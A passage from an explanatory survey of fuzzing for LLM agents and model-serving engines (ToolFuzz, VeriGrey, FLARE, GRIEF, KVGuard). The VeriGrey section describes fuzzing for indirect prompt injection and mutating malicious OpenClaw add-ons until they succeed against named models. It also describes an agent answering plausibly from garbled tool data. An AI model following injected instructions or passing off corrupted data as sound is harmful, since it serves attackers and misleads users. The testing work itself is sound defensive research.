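Fuzzing probably makes the judge's errors a bigger problem. If the fuzzer keeps the prompts that the judge scores as closest to failure, it will also keep and mutate prompts that the judge scores incorrectly. A calibration set of ordinary prompts wouldn't show how often the judge is wrong on these.

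In one baseline from Milev and colleagues' tests of agents, a model wrote 7,308 prompts and a judge flagged 124 of the agent's answers. Only 11 of these were real failures. The judge wrongly flagged answers to only 1.5% of the prompts, but because real failures were so rare, 91% of its reports were false.

### Faults in an agent's tools

An agent decides which tool to call by reading the tool's documentation, so a mistake in the documentation can cause a failure even if the tool's code is correct. ToolFuzz, Milev and colleagues' system, looks for two kinds of failure. To find requests that crash a tool, it takes these steps:

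1. Call the tool directly with many generated arguments and save those that cause an error. The generator also watches how the tool processes its input, so that it can match the expected format.
2. Ask the agent's model to call the tool with those arguments, and discard any that it refuses because they don't fit the documentation.
3. Have a model write a natural request that should lead to the same arguments.
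4. Give the request to the agent, and report a failure if the tool still crashes.

For instance, the fuzzer found that a map tool failed on searches of 100 characters or more, a limit that its documentation didn't mention.

ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors using 3,297 prompts. Two baselines in which a model simply wrote test prompts found 38 errors using 28,824 prompts and 42 using 20,440. ToolFuzz did most of its searching in its first step, which doesn't run the whole agent.

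To find wrong answers, ToolFuzz writes several versions of a request, such as asking for a "grocery store" or a "supermarket" near the same city. It compares the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs, and has a judge compare the final answers with an expected answer from another model. It reports a failure only if all three checks fail. This produced 1,156 reports, of which 622 were real failures. The other 46% were false, a rate that is still high but about half that of the baseline that found 11 real failures.

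One of the real failures involved PubMed, a database of medical papers. An agent asked for papers from 2020 and got one from 2024, because the tool's documentation left out the syntax for searching by date. Adding the syntax fixed the problem. Milev and colleagues also had a model rewrite other documentation using the failures ToolFuzz found. On a set of file-management tasks, this raised one agent's success rate from 22% to 33%. When the model rewrote the documentation without seeing the failures, the rate rose to between 30% and 32%, so most of the gain came from clearer writing in general.

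Other work tests the tools' code or the agent's understanding of a request. *ToFu* (2026) describes a system that generates harnesses and oracles from the descriptions and other metadata supplied with each tool. It tested 3,405 tools and found 253 verified bugs in 118 open-source MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol. *TAI3* starts from realistic tasks based on the tools' documentation and mutates them to find cases where the agent misunderstands what the user wants.

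### VeriGrey

In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the greybox loop to the whole agent. Their fuzzer looks for indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows an attacker's instructions found in outside material, such as a web page. The researchers argue that branch coverage is poor feedback here because an agent can run the same code whether the model chooses a tool that reads a file or one that overwrites it.

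VeriGrey therefore adds a small wrapper to each tool. The wrapper records the tool's name and arguments, then runs the tool as usual. The fuzzer keeps an input if it leads to a sequence of tool calls that no earlier input produced. The seed gets one unit of energy for the new sequence, another if the agent used a new tool, and another if the sequence contains a new transition from one tool to the next, which is like a new edge in a program.

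To illustrate the rule, suppose a coding agent's earlier run called `search`, `read` and `edit`, in that order (arguments omitted here).

| Next runs, in order | New tool? | New move? | New sequence? | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, edit, test | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| read, search, edit | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| search, read, search, read, edit | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| search, read, edit | No | No | No | Discard |

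Agents are too expensive to run at the far higher energies that AFL++ uses. A language model does the mutation, using the previous sequence of tool calls to help choose the next change.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for office work, travel, banking and messaging. It has a hand-written check for each attack goal, so these results don't depend on a judge. Zhang and colleagues ran 97 campaigns per model, each with up to 100 runs of the agent. The code for an existing blackbox fuzzer wasn't available, so they wrote their own baseline based on its design. The figures are the average share of attack goals reached at least once in a campaign:

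| Model | Blackbox baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The same model ran both the agent and the fuzzer. A high figure can mean that the agent was easy to mislead or that the fuzzer was effective, so the table is a poor guide to which model is safest.

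VeriGrey differs from the baseline in its mutation method as well as its feedback. Zhang and colleagues switched each of these off separately with GPT-4.1:

| Configuration | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbox baseline | 37.7% | 11.3% |
| VeriGrey without its mutation method | 44.0% | 13.4% |
| VeriGrey without feedback | 59.6% | 21.6% |
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the mutation method. Feedback adds 11.1 points overall, but it doubles the success rate on hard goals, many of which need a long series of tool calls. Greybox feedback should help most on these goals, because the fuzzer can keep an input that gets the agent partway to the goal.

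The researchers also used VeriGrey to compare defences on about a third of the tasks. The best was a filter that decides in advance which tools a task needs and blocks the others. It reduced VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7% to 17.4%. With the filter, the agent still completed 81.7% of its normal tasks when not under attack, compared with 85.0% without it. A detector for suspicious text reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 21.6%, but the agent completed only 50.4% of its normal tasks.

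On Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey reached nine of ten attack goals, compared with six for the baseline. For OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, Zhang and colleagues added a verifier agent that converses with the agent under test, responds to its actions, and uses mutation when needed. They started from ten malicious add-ons that scanners had flagged in a public collection. Only one of the ten original add-ons succeeded with each model. After up to 20 runs per add-on, mutated versions of all ten succeeded with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

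The OpenClaw study doesn't include a blackbox fuzzer for comparison or a version without the verifier agent. It shows that resisting the known form of an attack isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much the verifier agent contributed.

### Coverage for agents and teams of agents

A sequence of tool calls can show that an agent did something new, but not how much remains untested. For that, a tester needs a list of everything the agent should be able to do. Kahani and Bagherzadeh take this list from the code that sets up a team of agents. It has four kinds of item:

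- every agent that a request can reach
- every tool that each agent may use
- every tool that an agent must not use
- every route by which one agent can hand work to another

One example is an airline's customer service system with three agents and two tools. It has two permitted pairings of agent and tool, four forbidden pairings and four handover routes, which makes 13 items when the three agents are included. A model writes a user request for each item and can revise it up to four times after seeing what the agents did.

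Across ten systems, the tests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers, according to the results table (the totals in the abstract differ slightly). They also got agents to attempt 23 of 248 forbidden tool uses. Most of the missed items involved several handovers in a row or agents with similar roles. Each test ran once with GPT-4.1 mini, so another run could give different results.

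Full coverage of this kind doesn't mean the answers are right. In one experiment, a tool returned garbled data and the agent sometimes replied with plausible content based on it. The test passed because the agent had called the right tool and hadn't crashed.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses coverage to guide a fuzzer for teams of agents. A model reads the program's code and lists the tasks each agent should perform, some ways the agent might go wrong, and the orders in which agents may act. Intra-agent coverage is the share of the listed behaviours that tests have triggered, and inter-agent coverage is the share of the permitted orders that tests have exercised. For example, a team that makes short videos might have a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The voice actor and the designer can work in either order, so there are two valid orders to cover.

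FLARE changes which model an agent uses, how random that model's answers are, and sometimes the starting order of the agents. It leaves the user's request alone, because mutating it would change what counts as a correct result. It favours seeds and mutations that increase either kind of coverage. One model then searches the logs for failures, and a second acts as judge and reviews the reported failures.

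On 16 small open-source programs, FLARE found 61 failures. Five were crashes, and the other 56 included agents that skipped a tool, acted out of turn or never stopped. One agent that was supposed to analyse property in Rome used data for Milan. Three other fuzzers, two of which mutate bytes, each found between two and six crashes and no other failures. They had no oracle for failures other than crashes, so the comparison provides little evidence of whether FLARE's coverage feedback helped.

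The coverage figures also depend on the model that measures them. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro throughout FLARE, inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% and intra-agent coverage from 91.4% to 81.6%, yet the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. An edge in a program either runs or doesn't, but FLARE uses a model to classify whether an agent's behaviour matches a description, so the results can differ between models.

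*AgentAssay* (2026) combines five coverage measures, including the share of tools tested and the share of supported models tested, by multiplying them together and taking the fifth root. A test set that scores 100% on four measures and 0% on the fifth gets 0% overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 80%. The stricter formula makes sense for agents because an agent that works well with one model can fail with another.

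Ordinary code coverage is still useful for the software around the model, which reads the model's output, calls tools and stores memory. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured it for ten widely used agents, focusing on code that depends on the model's output, since that code has to handle almost anything a model might write. On average, the developers' own tests covered 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in this code. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. The tests caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted in this code.

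Xiong and colleagues then built a system in which a language model writes tests for this code. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. The system isn't a fuzzer, but its results show that many faults in agents are ordinary software bugs. Testers can look for these without paying for a model call on every run or relying on a judge.

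### Whether this is still greybox fuzzing

Anyone who can send a prompt to a model can score its answer, so the score contains no information about the model's internals. "Feedback-guided blackbox fuzzer" would be a more accurate name for a prompt fuzzer that uses only such a score.

The distinction affects what the search can find. In the "HI!" example, the program's output is the same for "H" as for any other wrong input, and only the coverage shows that "H" is closer to the crash. A score on the output can guide the search this way only if partial progress changes the output. If every unsuccessful prompt gets the same refusal or the same correct answer, the fuzzer has no basis for keeping one prompt over another.

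VeriGrey fits the term "greybox" better because it records tool calls from within the agent, which can change even when the final answer doesn't. The model itself remains a blackbox. FLARE also uses logs from inside the program, but it reads the source code first, which is closer to whitebox testing. Milev and colleagues use "gray-box" differently, for a baseline in which a model reads a tool's name and documentation before writing prompts. This gives the model some information about the target in advance, but the baseline doesn't use feedback from one run to choose the next input.

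## Fuzzing the servers that run language models

A prompt fuzzer sends a model one request at a time, but a company that offers a language model has to answer many people at once. It does this with software called a serving system, or inference engine, which decides which requests run together and which stored results they share. A mistake in those decisions can corrupt an answer even when the model and prompt are fine. Most published testing covers vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used open-source serving systems.

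### What a serving system does

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. The server processes the whole prompt, a step called prefill, then runs the model again for every token of the answer. Running the model on a single request would leave most of the GPU idle, so the server combines requests into a batch. Requests join as they arrive and leave as they finish.

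For every token it processes, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it needs again for each later token. The server stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as an app's standard instructions, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and use them for both requests, which is called prefix sharing. Many servers also load adapters, usually LoRA, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task or customer. This lets one copy of a large model serve many customers who each want a slightly different version.

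Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, describe how these systems manage the cache. The server reserves one large area of GPU memory and divides it into blocks of equal size. A counter for each block records how many users it has, and a block table for each request lists the blocks that hold its text. When a counter falls to zero, the server can give the block to another request. Here are the counters for two requests that share their opening words:

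| Event | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A arrives and takes two blocks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Request B arrives and shares A's first block | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A finishes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B may read block 0 but must write its own text elsewhere, because anything it wrote there would change A's prompt too.

### Bugs that need several requests

Cheong and colleagues illustrate a past SGLang bug with three short prompts. After a request beginning "It is" finished, the server should have kept the block holding the keys and values for those words so it could reuse them. Instead, it marked the block as free and gave it to a second request, which overwrote the contents with the keys and values for "I see". A third request beginning "It is" was then given that block, so the model answered the wrong prompt.

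All three requests were valid, and each would have worked if sent alone to a fresh server, so testing them separately would not have revealed a bug.

In an ordinary C program, this would be a use of freed memory, and AddressSanitizer would report it. Ordinary sanitizers can't detect it here because the server never returned the memory to the system. It only changed its records of which request was using which block, so the address the third request read from was still valid. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which GPU-Fuzz relied on, has the same limitation.

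KVGuard is a sanitizer for the cache. It records which requests may read or write each block and which parts of the block hold real data, and checks every step against these records. In tests, it detected all 29 past cache bugs collected from vLLM and SGLang, found eight new ones, and gave no false alarms. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. KVGuard only checks the traffic it is given, so a tester still needs a way to produce the combination of requests that triggers a bug.

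The risk grows when several servers share one store of cached results. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) studies stores whose lookup key omits an important part of the server's configuration, such as the adapter or the version of the weights. An ordinary request can then retrieve attention keys and values computed by a server with a different configuration.

### How many bugs are not crashes

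A fuzzer that reports only crashes would miss all of these errors. To find out how common such errors are, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from five engines by hand. They used issues that developers had closed by December 2024, and found that over 35% of the bugs showed symptoms other than a crash. That total includes problems with installing an engine or converting a model's files, which nearly always end in a crash. Among the 664 bugs that appeared while loading or serving a model, 45% were not crashes:

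| Symptom while serving | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 363 | 55% |
| Unexpected output | 121 | 18% |
| A feature fails but the engine keeps running | 93 | 14% |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 8% |
| Hang | 30 | 5% |
| Silent internal error | 4 | 1% |

Of the bugs with unexpected output, 102 affected the text of the answer. The most common sign was garbled characters (37 bugs), followed by meaningless text (20). Another 17 bugs made the engine give inconsistent answers with all randomness switched off. The rest caused answers that were the wrong length or repetitive. A simple program can detect some of these signs without having the right answer to compare against.

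The study is weaker evidence that overlapping requests are a common cause. Liu and colleagues attributed 39 bugs to concurrent work and 11 to cache management, together about 5% of the causes they recorded. This may be an undercount, because some bugs go unnoticed and unreported. The University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* points out that a user who receives a fluent wrong answer may assume the model hallucinated. The study also left out SGLang, the source of 22 of KVGuard's 29 past bugs.

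### A request trace as the input

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer) to test the servers that run language models. They described it in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, released in May 2026.

A string of bytes or a single prompt can't express when two requests overlap. GRIEF's input is therefore a request trace, a time-stamped list of the events that several clients send to a server. A very small trace might look like this:

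| Time | Event | Request ID | Prompt family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send | 1 | P |
| 10 ms | Send | 2 | Q |
| 30 ms | Cancel | 1 | |
| 50 ms | Send | 3 | P |

The request ID identifies one request, so that a later event can cancel or disconnect it. The prompt family determines its prompt text. Requests 1 and 3 are separate but have identical prompts, and family P keeps that prompt in every later run.

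Because GRIEF keeps the text fixed, it can use a metamorphic rule that changing what other clients do shouldn't change the answer to a prompt. If request 3 gets one answer when it runs alone and a different one when request 2 is still running, the prompt can't have caused the difference.

GRIEF generates its own prompts. The opening of each prompt depends on its intended length and structure, and the ending depends on its family. The fuzzer can therefore control which requests should share a cached opening while keeping their full prompts different.

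It changes traces in three ways. This table applies each to the small example:

| Mutation | Change | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Send request 3 at 5 ms instead of 50 ms | Put it in the same batch as request 1 |
| Event | Replace the cancellation with a disconnection | Run different clean-up code |
| Splicing | Add part of another trace | Make requests from both traces compete for the cache |

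Splicing can easily produce invalid traces, such as one that cancels a request that was never sent. GRIEF repairs them by shifting the times, assigning new request IDs and removing events that no longer refer to anything. It also has a directed form of splicing, which aligns the cache-filling part of one trace with the heavy-load part of another. The aim is to store shared data and then disturb it while the server is busy.

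### Feedback from a running server

GRIEF uses latency, the outcome of each request, resource use and KV cache events as feedback. It keeps traces that caused abnormal behaviour or put the server under high pressure, and mutates them further.

None of GRIEF's signals measures code coverage. A scheduler probably runs much the same code in every busy period, so edge coverage would level off while most combinations of requests remained untested. But GRIEF's signals are noisy. The same trace can take longer on a second run because the operating system was doing something else, so a trace can enter the corpus by chance.

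Each run is also slow. In one campaign, GRIEF took about two minutes to run just under 200 traces. At that rate, it would run about 48,000 traces in eight hours.

### Confirming a failure in a noisy system

Even a correct server can give different answers to the same prompt with all randomness switched off. Batch size affects which GPU routines run and therefore how they round numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then based on different text. vLLM has a mode that prevents this, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*, but it is still in beta.

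GRIEF separates such noise from bugs by checking suspicious traces in stages. After every trace, it runs behavioural checks for timeouts, stalls, a severe delay before the first token, corrupted output, and cache memory that the server never recovers. If a check finds a possible problem, GRIEF only queues the trace for confirmation.

To confirm a changed answer, GRIEF replays the trace under controlled conditions, always choosing the most likely token, and has the server report the log-probability of each candidate token. This is the natural logarithm of the token's probability, so it is closer to zero for likelier tokens. GRIEF then does the following:

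1. Find the first position where the original answer and the replayed answer differ. If there is none, dismiss the case.
2. At that position, subtract the original token's log-probability in the replay from the replayed token's.
3. If the difference is below a set tolerance and the original token is among the replay's top few candidates, dismiss the case as a near-tie.
4. Otherwise, treat it as a real failure.

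Only the first difference between two runs is informative. Before it, both runs have the same text, but afterwards the model is continuing two different texts, so later differences are expected.

Here is the rule applied to two invented cases, with a tolerance of 0.5 and the original token among the top five candidates in both:

| | Near-tie | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Token in the original run | "large" | "Rome" |
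| Token in the replay | "big" | "Paris" |
| Replay's probability for the original token | 0.39 | 0.0002 |
| Replay's probability for the replayed token | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Log-probabilities, original and replayed | −0.94 and −0.89 | −8.52 and −0.03 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 8.49 |
| Result | Dismiss | Keep |

Rounding could easily turn "big" into "large". In the other case, "Paris" is nearly 5,000 times as likely as "Rome" on replay, so something other than rounding probably changed the model's calculation in the original run.

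Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as deliberately conservative. A bug that only slightly disturbs the probabilities will look like a near-tie, so GRIEF will discard it. GRIEF will also miss a bug that alters the original run and the replay in the same way, because their answers will match.

The last stage checks the cache's contents, using a stream of events from the server. GRIEF searches for signs of a fault, such as a block shared by requests with different adapters, or two different texts stored under the same identifier. This can expose a fault before any answer has visibly changed. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the five reruns, which means at least four.

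### What GRIEF found

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model with half a billion parameters, so that each trace would finish quickly. The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10 and two had CVEs. Its table of results, however, lists only 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
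|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Abnormal performance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The confirmed reports add up to 10, so the two missing findings must be unconfirmed. By July 2026, the University of Maryland gave the totals as 16 vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed, and four CVEs.

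Zhao and colleagues examined one failure of each type in detail. In each case the attacker is an ordinary client who sends only valid requests. The researchers withheld some details of the triggers because many servers may still be vulnerable.

In the vLLM corruption case, a request changed the answers that other users received. The researchers gave school maths problems to Qwen3-8B, a larger model, and ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside the triggering request. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. With the triggering request, some of them changed, and the server reported no error. For one problem, the model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Alongside the triggering request, it answered 63 all ten times, in fluent prose, because it had left out one of the numbers. Other answers repeated themselves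 or gave a result before the reasoning.

In the performance case, one attacking client almost stopped a vLLM server for eight other clients that were sending requests throughout. The attacker never had more than one request running at a time.

| Phase | Requests that received a first token | Median wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 seconds |
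| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

The medians imply a slowdown of about 1,550 times, although the paper's text gives 1,361. The median during the attack also understates the problem, because it covers only the 16 requests that received any response. After those, the other clients received nothing until the attack ended.

A trace showed that the operating system kept suspending the central loop that hands work to the GPU, leaving the GPU idle. The victims were therefore not simply queueing behind an expensive request. A fairer queue inside vLLM wouldn't help, because the code that manages the queue doesn't run while the loop is suspended.

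The third failure shut down an SGLang server that was using adapters, and GRIEF found it in about two minutes. The scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters that were loaded, and an internal check then ended the process. The server kept answering other requests normally between the mismatch and the crash, so its log contained little evidence of the cause. GRIEF had saved the whole trace, and replaying it crashed a new server in about ten seconds.

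### The disputed CVE

The evidence for the corruption case has weakened since the paper appeared. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the public record for this bug, was updated in August and marks it as disputed. The proposed patch did not fix the problem, and an unnamed third party suggests that there may be no bug, because the extra request may have only changed the batch size and ordinary rounding may have caused the apparent corruption. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy of the record in another database, still listed the dispute in late October.

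Zhao and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out. The ordinary request in their control condition may have produced a different batch size from the triggering one. When they replaced the triggering request's text with two unrelated texts, they got exactly the same wrong answers. They take this to mean that the request disturbs the server's stored state regardless of its text. But rounding could produce the same result, because it depends on the size and timing of a batch rather than on the words in it.

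The published example with the outfits fits the rounding explanation rather well. The right and wrong answers are identical until one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2", and the wrong sum comes a few sentences later. Two such phrases could easily be almost equally probable. Under GRIEF's rule, the case counts as a failure only if one phrase was much more probable than the other in the replay, and the example doesn't include the probabilities.

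The paper doesn't describe repeating the experiment in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which would be a more direct test. If the wrong answers persisted in that mode, rounding could not be the cause.

Cache corruption is still a real problem. Developers had already fixed KVGuard's 29 past bugs, and maintainers had confirmed six other corruption findings from GRIEF. But a CVE shows only that somebody reported a vulnerability and a database accepted the report, and Schloegel and colleagues found that many of the CVEs in fuzzing papers also don't stand up to scrutiny.

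The University of Maryland's article reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the bug in their case study does not behave like a direct leak of text, so the article's statement must be based on a different finding.

### How much the feedback helped

GRIEF's results show that request traces are useful inputs, but they don't show that greybox search is a good way to choose them, because the paper doesn't compare GRIEF with randomly generated traces or with a version that ignores feedback. GRIEF found the adapter crash in fewer than 200 traces, and random traces might have found it about as quickly.

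The paper includes a chart that shows pressure on the server rising until the crash. However, the chart's main line tracks the highest pressure so far, which can never fall and would tend to rise in a random search too. Zhao and colleagues use the pressure score only to illustrate the campaign, not to guide it. In other fuzzers, the effect of feedback has ranged from nothing measurable, for Gentoo's generators, to a doubling of VeriGrey's success on hard goals, so its effect in GRIEF could be anywhere in that range.

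It is also unclear how far results from such a small model apply to larger ones. The scheduler and cache manager are largely the same software whichever model they serve, so a mistake in their bookkeeping should affect large models too. The latency figures are less likely to carry over, because a small model needs little GPU time per token, which makes any CPU delay a large share of the total. The same delay might be much less noticeable with a model a hundred times larger, though each request would also use more cache memory and could cause other problems.

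A campaign on one small model can also miss bugs that depend on particular model designs or server setups. Seven of KVGuard's 37 past and new bugs involve sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend and which many models don't use. Others arise only when prefill and token generation run on separate machines, and GRIEF's campaigns used a single GPU.

The paper counts confirmed bugs but doesn't report how many of them developers have fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes what appears to be the adapter crash, in the same version and component of SGLang. It rates the bug's severity as low, at 2.9 out of 10, partly because the attack is difficult to carry out. In July, a proposed fix was still waiting for approval. vLLM's developers have fixed a similar bug from outside the paper. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234* describes it as a fault that a combination of valid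 requests could trigger before version 0.24.0.

### Other ways to test an engine

There is still little published work on fuzzing serving systems. The project most similar to GRIEF is botirk38's *Fracture*, a small open-source project that doesn't use requests. It saves a snapshot of an engine's internal state, alters the block tables, the scheduler's queues or the stored prefixes, and runs the engine for another step. An oracle then checks whether the engine crashed or broke a rule.

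This could reach rare states much faster than waiting for the right combination of requests, and restoring a snapshot makes a failure easy to repeat. But Fracture can also create states that no series of requests would produce, so a crash from such a state isn't necessarily a bug. The project has published no results, and the bugs listed in its description are examples of what it is meant to find.

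After a test reveals a wrong answer, the faulty component still has to be found. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a form of differential testing. It runs the suspect engine and a trusted one on the same input, compares their intermediate results, and looks for the component where they first diverge. On 17 past bugs from vLLM and SGLang, its first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, and each case cost about $30. It also found four new bugs that developers confirmed.
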